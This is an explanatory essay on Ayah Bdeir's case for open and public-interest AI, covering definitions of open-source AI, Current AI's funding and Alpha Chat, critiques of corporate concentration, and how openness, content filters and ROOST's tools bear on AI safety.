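# Ayah Bdeir's arguments for open and public-interest AI in the safety debate

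## Ayah Bdeir's work and what open AI means

Ayah Bdeir is a Lebanese engineer and entrepreneur who has run Current AI since January 2026. Current AI is a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that funds public-interest AI, meaning systems meant to serve the public rather than earn a return for investors. In the debate over AI safety, she argues that AI which outsiders can inspect, change and share is safer than AI that a few companies keep to themselves, and that it limits those companies' power. Critics answer that openness lets people with bad intentions disable a model's safeguards.

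People on both sides of the debate use the word "open" loosely. It can describe a finished model that a company lets anyone download, or a release in which a laboratory publishes every document its model learned from, but outsiders can do far more with the laboratory's release. Bdeir has spent much of her time since 2023 trying to clarify what the word means, and her arguments are hard to judge without knowing what that work produced.

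### From open hardware to AI

Bdeir earned degrees in computer engineering and sociology at the American University of Beirut and a master's at the MIT Media Lab. In 2008, while she was an artist at Eyebeam, an art and technology lab in New York, she built the first version of littleBits, a set of small electronic modules that snap together with magnets. She made it for designers, but children loved it, and in 2011 she founded a company that reached some 20,000 schools before she sold it in 2019. She recounted this history in mid-2026 on a podcast from MIT Solve, an initiative that supports social entrepreneurs. The transcript, Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*, has the clearest account of how it bears on AI. She said that children who made a light come on felt pride as well as wonder, and that she misses this pride in AI, which reaches people as a "black box" from "a handful of companies".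 Her complaint is about agency, so it would stand even if all of those companies ran their models safely.

Her hardware years also gave her practice in drafting definitions. The *Biography* on her website credits her with co-writing the first Open Source Hardware Definition, which sets the terms a device must meet to be called open source. She then led AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, before moving to Current AI. When OpenAI bought the device company Io, she complained in an essay, *Why AI hardware needs to be open*, that the future was again being "engineered in secret by a handful of people". In early 2026 she explained to Rest of World why Current AI had built a handheld device that runs AI models offline.

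### Her own words and the co-written record

The safety argument first appears in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, in the "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness" (the joint statement). Bdeir, Mozilla's Mark Surman and Camille François of Columbia University drafted it, and more than 1,800 people signed it, according to *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics (IGP). Mozilla and IGP then held two workshops, the Columbia Convenings. The first, in February 2024, was about what "open" should mean for AI and led to a paper that May with 16 authors. Bdeir was the fifth author and one of two contacts for correspondence. The second workshop, in November 2024, was about safety, and Bdeir was a lead author of the paper that followed in June 2025 (the safety proceedings).

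All of that is joint work. On her own, Bdeir wrote the essay on hardware, gave press interviews in June and August 2024, appeared on a podcast that October, and has given interviews in 2026 as head of Current AI. She is blunter on her own than in her joint work. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024), which she wrote with François, acknowledges that some supporters of openness want models released in stages and others want every part as open as possible. On the MIT Solve podcast, she said that AI owes its existence to decades of open source work and that closing it off now is "just wrong on so many levels".

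### What there is to open

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. To produce them, developers run code over an enormous collection of text again and again, adjusting the weights until the model predicts the text well. They then train the model on smaller collections, first examples of good answers and then records of which answers people preferred. A separate program loads the finished weights and produces replies. The documentation covers where the data came from, how the developers filtered it, what the model is for and how it did on tests.

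Openness is simpler to define for ordinary software than for AI. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a program that runs. Anyone with the source code can read the program, change it and build it again, so publishing the source is nearly enough to make software open. No single part of an AI model makes all of this possible. Anyone with the weights can alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples, without the original data. But they can't tell from the weights what data the model learned from. A developer may also discover that some of that data was fraudulent, or that its owner has withdrawn consent. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), the paper from the February 2024 convening, points out that there is no easy way to remove such data from the weights short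 of retraining the whole system.

Developers disagree about which part of an AI model is its source code. Some liken training to compiling, which would make the data the source. Others reply that the weights are what people actually modify. Basdevant and colleagues record the disagreement without resolving it. Both sides seem to be right about different things, since the weights are enough to change a model but the data matters for understanding why it behaves as it does.

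Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo are open to different degrees. Llama is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and training code are public. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama and, as Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* noted in October 2024, gave no information about how it chose the training data. In February 2024, the Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released OLMo's weights along with the full datasets, the training and evaluation code, the training logs, and more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

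A user can run either model on her own machine and fine-tune it. With OLMo she can also search the training text for a particular book, check whether it contained a test question, or step through the checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared. With Llama she can only guess at these things. The first OLMo models were smaller, though, with one billion and seven billion weights, while Meta had already released a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion. Nathan Lambert works at the Allen Institute and co-wrote the Columbia paper. In *On the current definition of open-source AI*, on his blog Interconnects, he wrote that Meta, Mistral and others release weights under special licences, and that only "a few small players" release truly open source models.

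### The Columbia framework

Basdevant and colleagues respond by asking which parts of a system are open, and how far, rather than whether the whole system is. Their framework begins with the model, which they divide into datasets, code and weights, and then subdivide further. Weights, for instance, include the final weights, the checkpoints, compressed versions, and the weights of the separate reward models that developers use to teach a system human preferences.

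They then widen the view to the whole AI stack, the layers that make up a working product. The layers below the model include chips, storage and the software that drives them. Those above it include the user interface, the hidden standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, and the logs it collects. Every layer can be described by its documentation, licensing and safeguards. This gives a rough grid for describing a chatbot in statements that other people can check. For example, its weights might be downloadable under a restrictive licence, its training data secret, its evaluation code public and its content filter closed.

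The paper also sorts earlier attempts to measure openness into three types. Some researchers use a gradient; the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman set out six levels of access in 2023, from fully closed to fully open. Others give a score, as a group at Radboud University did when it rated chatbots on 13 criteria. Still others classify systems as either open or closed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, objected that one scoring index treats transparency as a goal in itself rather than a means to other goals such as accountability.

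The Columbia framework deliberately omits a list of requirements, and the group that wrote it would probably have struggled to agree on one. It included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which kept its training data private; Lambert, whose institute published everything; and Stefano Maffulli, whose organisation was writing its own list. They could all agree on a vocabulary. But without requirements, no developer can fail the framework, and a company that opens very little can describe itself quite accurately in its terms.

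The grid still helps show how much openness Bdeir's own arguments need. In Tech Brew's *The divide over open-source AI, explained* (June 2024), she asked how anyone could know whether "black-box systems" were behaving properly or were biased. On the MIT Solve podcast, she gave the example of asking an image generator for a picture of an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan. It drew orange hummus, small and nearly empty plates, and no water. She then spent what felt like a whole day trying to find out which images the system had learned from. Downloading the model's weights would not have told her. Basdevant and colleagues tie the study of bias to open training data in particular, and credit open weights with other benefits, such as letting developers build on a model and researchers examine its internals. Bdeir's case for outside scrutiny therefore largely requires openness closer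 to OLMo's than to Llama's.

### The yes-or-no definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), Maffulli's organisation, has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Willison (2024) quotes these from the August draft in *Debate over “open source AI” term brings new push to formalize definition*.

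The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had to translate the freedoms into a fixed list of components, which it based partly on a graded vote. Its working groups voted on each component of an AI system, and the organisers compared each total with the mean number of votes per component. A component with more than twice the mean counted as required, one with 1.5 to 2 times the mean as likely required, and one with less than half the mean was excluded. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that the process ended in a checklist of 17 components, after a review of the legal documents for each one.

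The hardest question was how open training data had to be. The August draft required developers to release their code and weights on open terms, but they could keep the dataset private if they described it well enough for someone with the right skills to build a "substantially equivalent" system from that data or something close to it.

Mozilla endorsed that draft two months before the final text. Bdeir wrote Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* with her colleagues Imo Udom and Nik Marda (Euronews, 2024), so its arguments are not hers alone. Their main reason for supporting a definition was to counter "openwashing", the practice of marketing restricted models as open source, and they named Llama 3 as an "open-ish" example. They argued that without an agreed definition, companies would label their products as they pleased, civil society groups would not get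 the components they need for testing, and lawmakers would write poor rules. They also granted that a binary definition was only one of several approaches and that this one would need refinement.

Backing both this and the Columbia grid is consistent because a researcher comparing two models wants detail, while a regulator deciding whether a developer qualifies for an exemption needs a yes or a no. In Tech Brew's *A new definition of open-source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024), Bdeir said she wanted upcoming regulations to have "an objective metric" to point to, instead of a "hand-wavy ability to slap a label on your AI system".

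In the same interview, she called the data requirement the most "hotly debated" part of the process. Purists had lobbied for the release of full datasets. She answered that developers often lack the right to distribute their training data, and that "opening up all the data could set them up for legal risk".

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that the OSI's definition "makes no sense" because it lets developers keep training data secret. A neural network gets its programming from that data, he argued, so the data is the source code. He suspected that companies that wanted both secrecy and the open source label had co-opted the OSI.

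The suspicion that the process was captured looks too strong, because Llama, the most prominent model to use the open source label, fails the definition. His point about data is harder to answer. Bdeir's reply explains why a developer might be unable to publish a dataset, which is a good reason not to blame the developer. It is a weaker reason to grant the label, because a user who cannot see the data is no better off for knowing that copyright prevented its release. The Mozilla post does make the practical defence that a stricter rule would have disqualified much AI that is otherwise open. Mozilla and EleutherAI were meanwhile trying to reduce the problem with guidance and tools to help developers build datasets they can lawfully share. OSI chair Tracy Hinds modestly described the exercise to Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, as an attempt to "drive a stake in the ground".

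### Where the definitions stand in 2026

The OSI's definition has not firmly settled what open source AI means. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026*, from a British organisation for open technology, calls the meaning unresolved, says the definition "did not gain support", and prefers measures that assess a system part by part. It also notes a shift in language from "open source" to "open weight" and "AI openness". The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) likewise coined the term "open spectrum AI" in *Untangling AI Openness* to replace "open source AI".

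The Columbia framework has fared better. A revised version, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. In it, François and colleagues keep the part-by-part description and again decline to give "a definitive list of requirements". Bdeir is probably one of those colleagues, since she was an author of the 2024 text and Columbia IGP's announcement counts Current AI among the institutions behind the article, but the announcement names only François and LeCun as authors. Mozilla's emphasis has shifted a little since it endorsed the OSI's draft. Its *A New Framework for Open Source AI* praises the article for treating openness as a matter of degree.

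*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the European Union make the OSI's definition the minimum for public funding and reward developers who go further, using graded schemes such as the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. That framework's top class, "Open Science", calls for every component, including training data, to be under an open licence.

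## Concentrated corporate power and the case for a public alternative

A rule about which open AI projects deserve public money assumes that governments should pay for open AI. Bdeir's argument that they should is mostly about power. On the MIT Solve podcast, the host, Hala Hanna, asked her what people lose if openness loses. According to Graham's transcript, Bdeir answered that technology governs every part of life, so everyone should be able to help design it; that AI exists because of open source, so closing it off is wrong; and that technology fails, so outsiders must be able to examine it. Her safety argument starts from that last premise. Earlier in the conversation, she said the matter was urgent because a few companies decide what AI everyone else gets, and there is only "a short period in which we can intercept that phenomenon".

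### Who gets to shape AI

Bdeir said that most people will never work for a big technology company in Silicon Valley. Technology that suits their lives has to draw on what they know, and she thinks openness is "the best mechanism" for including them.

AI's reach is a good reason for the public to have some influence over it, but Bdeir still has to explain why openness would provide that influence better than regulation would. Medicines and power grids also shape everyone's life, yet few people think patients should reformulate their own drugs. Patients have a say through regulators, courts and elections.

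Regulators can't easily make a company build a good product for people with little money to spend, even though they can stop it from selling a bad one. In The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (July 2026), Bdeir says large firms build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, without having to persuade a technology company to do it.

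Openness doesn't help everyone equally, though. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, Kelkar (2026) argues that the open source movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. A farmer who reads no English gains nothing from the right to fine-tune a model unless someone with the skill does it for her. Bdeir seems to accept this in practice, since Current AI pays organisations to do this kind of work.

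Bdeir also cares about consent, which can conflict with openness. She points out that missionary translations of the Bible become training data for some Indigenous languages before the communities have agreed. The Māori broadcaster's licence keeps its recordings with the people who gave them. Such a licence would probably fail the usual tests of open source, which require that anyone can use the material for any purpose. Her first premise is therefore sometimes a reason to keep data closed, so she can't want everything to be open.

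### Whether AI owes anything to its open origins

The history behind her second premise is largely right. Kelkar quotes his colleague Ben Recht, who remembers optimisation research as a much more open field before large language models turned machine learning towards "consolidated, closed development". But some of today's big companies helped build what they now draw on. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, and Google and Meta released TensorFlow and PyTorch, software libraries that many AI researchers came to rely on.

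This history makes a weaker case that companies have a duty to contribute back. Some open source licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to share the changes. Many others, including those on most AI tools, let a company build a closed product as long as it credits the original. The programmers who chose those licences gave that permission knowingly, so a company that uses the shared code and stops contributing hasn't broken a promise, though it may be ungrateful.

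Bdeir's second, more practical premise is that closing AI off "does not continue the progress that it relied on". So far there is little evidence for this prediction. On 1 September 2026, the top four models in the ranking that Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open, with open models about four months behind. Closed laboratories have kept advancing quickly. Recht complains that people outside them no longer matter, since small innovations on small models have "no relevance or impact". This is a real loss of participation, but Bdeir's first premise already covers that. The second adds little except a reminder that closing AI was a business decision and that companies could have chosen otherwise.

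### Why she sells sovereignty instead of safety

Hanna said closed AI has been winning economically and asked Bdeir how openness could do the same. "You have to sell the medicine with the sugar," Bdeir replied. At littleBits, nobody wanted to buy a box that promised to make children smarter, so the company sold it as fun and the learning came with it. She thinks openness has the same problem: "we can't sell openness for its safety values on its own".

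For governments, the appeal is resilience and sovereignty. Bdeir said many worry that political decisions in the United States will affect the American technology companies they rely on. If a ministry uses a model through an American company's servers, the company can change the terms or cut off the service, whether by choice or on the US government's orders. A ministry with the weights on its own machines would still have a working copy. Bdeir acknowledged that this demand didn't simply appear, and said that Current AI is "part of trying to create that drive".

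This is a shrewd way to pitch openness to governments, but they can act on it without adopting all the openness Bdeir wants. A state that only wants a model nobody can switch off needs the weights and a licence to use them, but not the training data, which Bdeir's case for outside scrutiny mostly depends on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the OSI's definition asks for. A government could build its AI strategy on models like these and know very little about what they were trained on.

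Governments can also fund AI sovereignty without supporting openness at all. In November 2026, Canada took a C$1.6 billion stake in Cohere, a private AI company, according to Disrupts' *Cohere's C$7bn Series E puts sovereign AI capital on the map* (2026). A government that pays for sovereignty may well want its own country to govern the AI, whereas Bdeir told Hanna that she wants an AI "not governed by any one country or any one company".

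### Fund, build, bridge

Through Current AI, Bdeir is trying to provide the public alternative she argues for. It launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, before she joined, with $400 million in commitments and the aim of raising $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the French government, Google, Salesforce, the AI Collaborative and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations as core partners. France put in €100 million. Nine countries, including Kenya, Chile and Switzerland, joined as country partners.

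Bdeir calls the strategy "fund, build, bridge". Funding means giving grants to people who make public-interest technology. Building means assembling an open AI stack, from hardware to applications, with outside developers, companies and governments. Bridging means linking these efforts into a movement. She described the organisation to Hanna as a technology company, a philanthropy and a government body at once, and admitted that this makes it complicated to run.

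Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. According to The Next Web, the projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside Amazonian territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Bdeir traces the culture grant programme to the day she spent on the badly drawn iftar. Current AI also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, the handheld offline device, which handles 22 Indian languages and has a design that others can build on. It has since agreed with Sakana AI, a Japanese company, to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities that large models serve poorly.

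### Alpha Chat, layer by layer

The best test so far of the "build" part is Alpha Chat, a chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks. It is the first product of AI Potluck, a 12-month project to make an easy-to-use AI product "entirely out of open source components" (AI Potluck, *AI built and owned by the public*).

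Current AI's chatbot runs on Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation of open-weight models that compared their data sources, openness, governance and language coverage, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Apertus was a natural choice by these criteria, since Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page lists its training data, code, weights and methods as open and describes training on more than 1,000 languages. Its openness is therefore closer to OLMo's than to Llama's, as Bdeir's argument about scrutiny requires.

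The model depends on the Swiss centre's public cluster, Alps, whose chips come from Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies in AI. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) reports that Alps grew in 2024 by 2,688 computing nodes holding nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips, and that the Swiss AI Initiative received grants of ten million chip-hours a year on it. That is roughly a tenth of what those chips could deliver running continuously.

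Current AI and its project partners run the chatbot built on the model. EPFL says it neither operates the service nor manages its users' data. The other components included safety tooling and computing power, though The Next Web doesn't say which supplier provided each. Some design choices show what a developer might do differently when it isn't trying to maximise use. Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or coax people to stay. It shows them how much time and energy they have used, lets them delete all their data with one click, and displays the tools it uses as it works.

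Since the launch, the Swiss team has released Apertus 1.5, which can interpret images and handle texts four times as long. By the end of October, AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* had introduced Alpha v0.2 with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." These releases are signs that the project is active, but they are not yet evidence that many people want to use it.

### The size of the gap

Current AI will have $500 million a year if it raises all the money it hopes for. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, which makes Current AI's hoped-for budget about 0.2% of Amazon's planned spending. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses and delivery equipment, but no plausible adjustment for them would close the gap.

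When asked whether $3.2 million in grants could make a difference, Bdeir answered that "Scale is not always the measure" and called judging by scale a "Big Tech paradigm". At the launch of Current AI, its founder, Martin Tisné, told Fortune that computing power was not the bottleneck for public goods in AI, and that he expected many projects to create public datasets instead (*France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, 2025).

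Tisné is probably right about speech models for neglected languages, because no amount of hardware makes up for recordings that nobody has collected. He is less convincing about Current AI's goal of a "public option" for everyone. Current AI could afford Apertus because Switzerland had already spent years paying for supercomputers. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen make a sensible distinction in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 report for the Decentralization Research Center based on 36 interviews. They conclude that chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and don't depend on matching frontier models.

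### Can openness disperse power?

A more basic objection is that openness may leave power concentrated, however much money Current AI raises. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this case in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They grant that open models can be inspected, reused and extended. But building and running AI at scale also takes computing power, data, labour and access to customers, all of which a few companies dominate. Openness can even help these companies, because when outsiders improve a tool that a company released and still steers, the company gets the improvements for free.

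This objection seriously weakens any argument that model weights should be published simply because a handful of companies dominate AI. Alpha Chat's model, Apertus, for example, is as open as a model can reasonably be, yet it depended on Nvidia's chips. Distribution may be an even harder problem. Google can put its assistant in front of people who already use its search engine and phones, whereas Alpha Chat has to persuade people to seek it out.

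The best reply accepts most of the objection. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), by Katherine Elkins and co-authors, describes frontier models as "impure public goods" because anyone may copy the weights, but they are useless without computing power and energy that somebody has to pay for. Open models therefore need public institutions to supply both. Switzerland is the obvious example, since a public centre provided the computing power, public universities did the research, and the grants listed public administration among the intended users. A government that adopts a model in its own offices and schools also solves part of the distribution problem.

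Even public institutions depend on the companies they are meant to offset. Public AI, a non-profit service that lets people use Apertus and other public models, lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners. Because the weights are open, the service could move them to another host if Amazon's terms became unacceptable, which a customer renting a closed model can't do. That option is valuable, but it falls well short of making the service independent.

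Bdeir's position is stronger than the one Widder, Whittaker and West attack, because she wants a whole public stack, not just downloadable models. But her argument now depends more on institutions than on openness, and Current AI is only partly a public institution. Brookings' *How public AI can strengthen democracy* proposes that a "transparent and accountable public agency" administer a public option. Voters can, at least in principle, punish a government that runs such an agency badly, but they have no comparable power over a partnership of states, foundations and technology companies.

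### Money from Google and Salesforce

Two of Current AI's core partners, Google and Salesforce, sell AI themselves. The founding announcement lists Google, while The Next Web names its laboratory DeepMind. Bdeir answers, "They're not investors, they're funders". Because they hold no shares, they have no claim on profits and no financial reason to push Alpha Chat towards advertising or subscriptions.

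Donors could still influence Current AI. It has some $2 billion left to raise, which gives it reason not to offend the donors it already has. It could drift towards work that no company objects to, such as preserving languages, and away from work that would lose them customers. Nothing in Current AI's record so far shows that this has happened. It chose a Swiss public model for its chatbot although Google publishes open-weight models, and one of its first grants was for audit tools. Its independence will be better tested if an audit using those tools finds something embarrassing about a funder's product.

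### Her place among advocates of openness

Bdeir offers openness to governments that want to depend less on the United States. Commercial supporters of open models often appeal to national interest too, but the title of a July 24, 2026 letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", ties openness to American leadership instead. Bdeir gave her MIT Solve interview and her remarks to the press about Alpha Chat before that date, so they can't show whether she agrees with the letter. Both positions could be right about the technology, since Washington's allies and rivals can all download and use open weights, but their political goals can't both be met.

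Osman takes a position between them in *Opensource AI Must Win*, a short manifesto from 2026. He shares Bdeir's fear of a world in which people can only rent intelligence from a few closed institutions, and he wants AI to stay "community-governed", but his practical programme is "American capacity with global open standards". The Sentient Foundation also warns against control by a handful of corporations, but Turner (2026) reports in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* that it mixes grants with investments in start-ups. The foundation also wants to build artificial general intelligence, whereas Current AI started with languages.

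Bdeir is closer to civil society groups such as Access Now, where Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026) presents openness as a way to give people more agency over AI. She also has commercial allies. The heads of Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses benefit from open models, signed an open letter supporting Current AI when it launched. She differs from them on who should own the resulting AI. A company that publishes its weights can stop whenever its strategy changes, and Bdeir wants an alternative that doesn't depend on any company's strategy.

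## How openness is supposed to make AI safer

Bdeir's third premise is that technology is imperfect, so people must be able to examine it and hold someone to account when it goes wrong. In Graham's transcript, she cites the use of AI in police departments, immigration departments and war, and asks, "How do you then examine it if it's not open?"

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings that Bdeir helped lead, cites reporting that poor machine translation has put asylum applications at risk. It also cites reports that error-prone targeting systems such as Lavender, which is not a language model, contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. These are good examples for Bdeir's argument because the people such systems harm never chose to use them and can't switch to a competitor.

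Publishing a model doesn't show outsiders how people use it, though. Anyone can download Llama, and Meta has also offered it to American national security agencies. An outsider with a copy still can't see what data an agency feeds it, what officials do with its answers, or how often those answers are wrong. Conversely, François and colleagues accept that auditors with access to a company's records could trace how it built a closed system. So the premise directly supports a right to examine these systems, and only indirectly supports publishing models.

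### What the iftar picture would have taken to explain

Bdeir's example of a badly drawn iftar has much lower stakes, but it shows what examining a system involves. She thinks the model made the mistakes in the picture because many pictures of the Arab world reflect colonial and Western ideas of it, and the model learned those ideas. Her explanation is plausible, but she had no way to check it.

If the company had published the weights, someone with the right skills could have run the model hundreds of times with different wordings to see whether the empty plates were a fluke. They could also have bypassed the company's software, which may rewrite a user's request before the model receives it, to rule out that rewriting as the cause. And they could have fine-tuned the model on photographs of real iftars until it showed food on the plates.

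Bdeir could not have learned from any of this which images caused the problem. She would have needed the training data, where she could have searched the captions for "iftar" and seen how many pictures there were and who took them. Even then, she would have found only a likely cause. To confirm it, somebody would have to retrain the model without those images, which few people can afford.

Open weights would have helped her correct the picture more than explain it. This is awkward for Bdeir, who defended a definition of open source AI that lets developers withhold their datasets, though she conceded to Capacity Media that it "may not be a perfect place to be". That definition would at least have entitled her to a description of the data. If the description had shown that most of the training pictures came from Western stock-photo agencies, it would have partly explained the picture.

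### The joint statement's case

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* concedes that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. It adds that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. It calls the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warns that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

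They want investment in openness to speed up independent research into what AI can do and what harm it causes, to help regulators monitor large systems, and to make it easier for new developers to build AI responsibly. The last purpose is more about competition than safety, since lower barriers also let in careless newcomers.

The signatories reject the claim that secrecy is the *only* protection, which is easy to reject even for someone who thinks the most dangerous models should stay closed. They also appeal to history without giving examples. François and colleagues later supplied one from computer security, quoting an American government agency's view that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. But nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads open source code to find a faulty line and send in a correction. Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, says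 the virtues of open source software "do not cleanly map on to AI".

The 1,821 signatories didn't agree on what outsiders need to see, either. Schneier and Stefano Maffulli both signed, but a year later they were on opposite sides of the dispute over secret training data.

The research aim has better evidence behind it than the statement offers. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares more than 250 publications whose methods needed a model's weights with more than 130 that used closed models. According to CSET's summary, five of the eight kinds of use it identifies were impossible without the weights, two mostly needed them, and one didn't. This shows that closing models would stop a lot of research, but not how much of that research makes anyone safer. Some of it,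 such as compressing models so that they run more cheaply, has little to do with safety.

Some safety research uses open-weight models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, for instance, is a set of tools for breaking down the internal activity of the company's open-weight Gemma 2 models into pieces that people can try to interpret. Two broad expert reviews, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agree that open weights make models easier for outsiders to study. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves, although they can't reproduce its training without the data and code.

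### From a slogan to a research agenda

More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists attended the one-day convening in San Francisco in November 2024. Twelve of them had spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper, according to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*. The safety proceedings were based on that paper and the day's discussions. Nobody ran an experiment or compared the harm done by open and closed systems. So when François and colleagues write that they "find" openness can enhance safety, they are reporting the judgement of well-informed people, at least 13 of whom had signed the joint statement.

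They describe three ways openness could help. Bdeir stresses one of them, independent scrutiny, in which outsiders find faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about.

Openness is also supposed to make AI safer through mitigation by many parties, in which each organisation that uses a model adds and adjusts its own safeguards. The reasoning is that safety depends at least as much on the whole system, and on what people use it for, as on the model. For example, speech-to-text tools have put violent language and imaginary treatments into patients' records, and a hospital is well placed to watch for such errors. An organisation that controls its own tools also avoids unexpected problems when a supplier updates a model. But most closed models that developers rent come with some safeguards built in, while someone who downloads an open model often has to assemble their own. Safety then depends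 on many deployers, including some with very little skill.

Finally, openness is supposed to make AI safer by allowing oversight that reflects different cultures. Early versions of Perspective API, Google's tool for rating abusive comments, rated comments as more abusive if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive training examples. People from these groups are likely to notice such faults early. François and colleagues suggest that communities could write their own sample questions and answers for fine-tuning a model. People who know what is served at iftar, for example, could then correct a model's mistakes about it. Members of a community will often disagree, though, so someone has to decide whose examples to use.

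The group also mapped existing tools against five kinds of harm: child abuse, other dangerous content, bias, leaks of private information, and attacks that trick a model into ignoring its rules. For each harm, it looked for tools to supply data, tune a model, filter its inputs and outputs, evaluate it, and monitor it in use. It found no open benchmark specifically for child safety. For bias, it listed test datasets and two evaluation tools but nothing for tuning, filtering or monitoring, so a developer could measure some kinds of bias but would find no listed tool to correct them.

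François and colleagues draw five research priorities from gaps like these: ways for affected communities to take part, better content filters, shared safety tools for open systems, safeguards for AI agents, and a wider idea of harm. The last priority is relevant to policing and war, because they complain that discussions of AI safety concentrate on a system's users and neglect the people it makes decisions about.

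### Why a filter's scores matter

A content safety filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a policy. Many filters score each message by how likely it is to be harmful and block any that score above a threshold.

In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 messages are harmful. A filter blocks 90 of them, but it also blocks 495 (5%) of the 9,900 harmless messages, so fewer than one in six blocked messages are harmful. Suppose the deployer then raises the score a message needs before the filter flags it, and the filter now blocks 70 harmful messages and 99 harmless ones. The change lets through 20 more harmful messages and blocks 396 fewer harmless ones.

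The first setting might well suit a children's game, while the second might suit a support service for survivors of violence, whose users need to describe what happened to them without being blocked. If the filter's supplier returns only "allow" or "block", both have to use the threshold the supplier chose. With the scores, each can test several thresholds on its own messages and pick one. François and colleagues point out that some standard measures of accuracy also require these scores, which several commercial services didn't provide.

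Using a filter takes very little openness. A company could return scores while keeping its weights and data secret, as Google did with Perspective API. With the weights, a deployer can also retrain the filter on her own rules or run it without sending private messages to anyone else.

François and colleagues acknowledge that the available filters were poor. Of the 20 they compared, 13 worked only in English, and only four came with their training data. Most handled only text, and few provided explanations for what they blocked. There was also no common way to test them across languages. A filter that catches 90% of harmful messages in English may catch far fewer in Arabic, and a deployer would have to run her own tests to find out.

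### What ROOST has delivered

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, has begun to fill some of these gaps. It grew out of research at Columbia that Mozilla supported with a small grant. In *ROOST*, Surman and Bdeir argued that start-ups, charities and governments lack even the basic safety tools that large technology companies have.

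ROOST now maintains two main products, Osprey and Coop. Osprey, which Discord built and donated, applies an organisation's rules to activity on its platform in real time. ROOST lists Bluesky and Matrix among Osprey's other users. Coop helps moderators review suspicious material, and can detect images of child abuse and report them to the American clearing house for such cases. ROOST bought the underlying technology from a start-up in July 2025, rebuilt it so that organisations could run it themselves, and released version 1.0 in June 2026, according to its *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026).

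ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) gives an example from a small company. Kyodo, a messaging platform, pays $260 a month to run Coop, and in its first two weeks of using the tool it found 19 threats to children that it would otherwise have missed. This is one customer's experience, but mitigation by many parties is meant to bring this kind of benefit.

Filters have progressed too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the company worked with ROOST to test and document an open-weight filter, and Mistral has released one that handles both text and images. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, October 2026) introduced a filter that reads a deployer's own policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The filter came with a guide to choosing models and setting thresholds, much like the "cookbook" that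 the San Francisco group had asked for.

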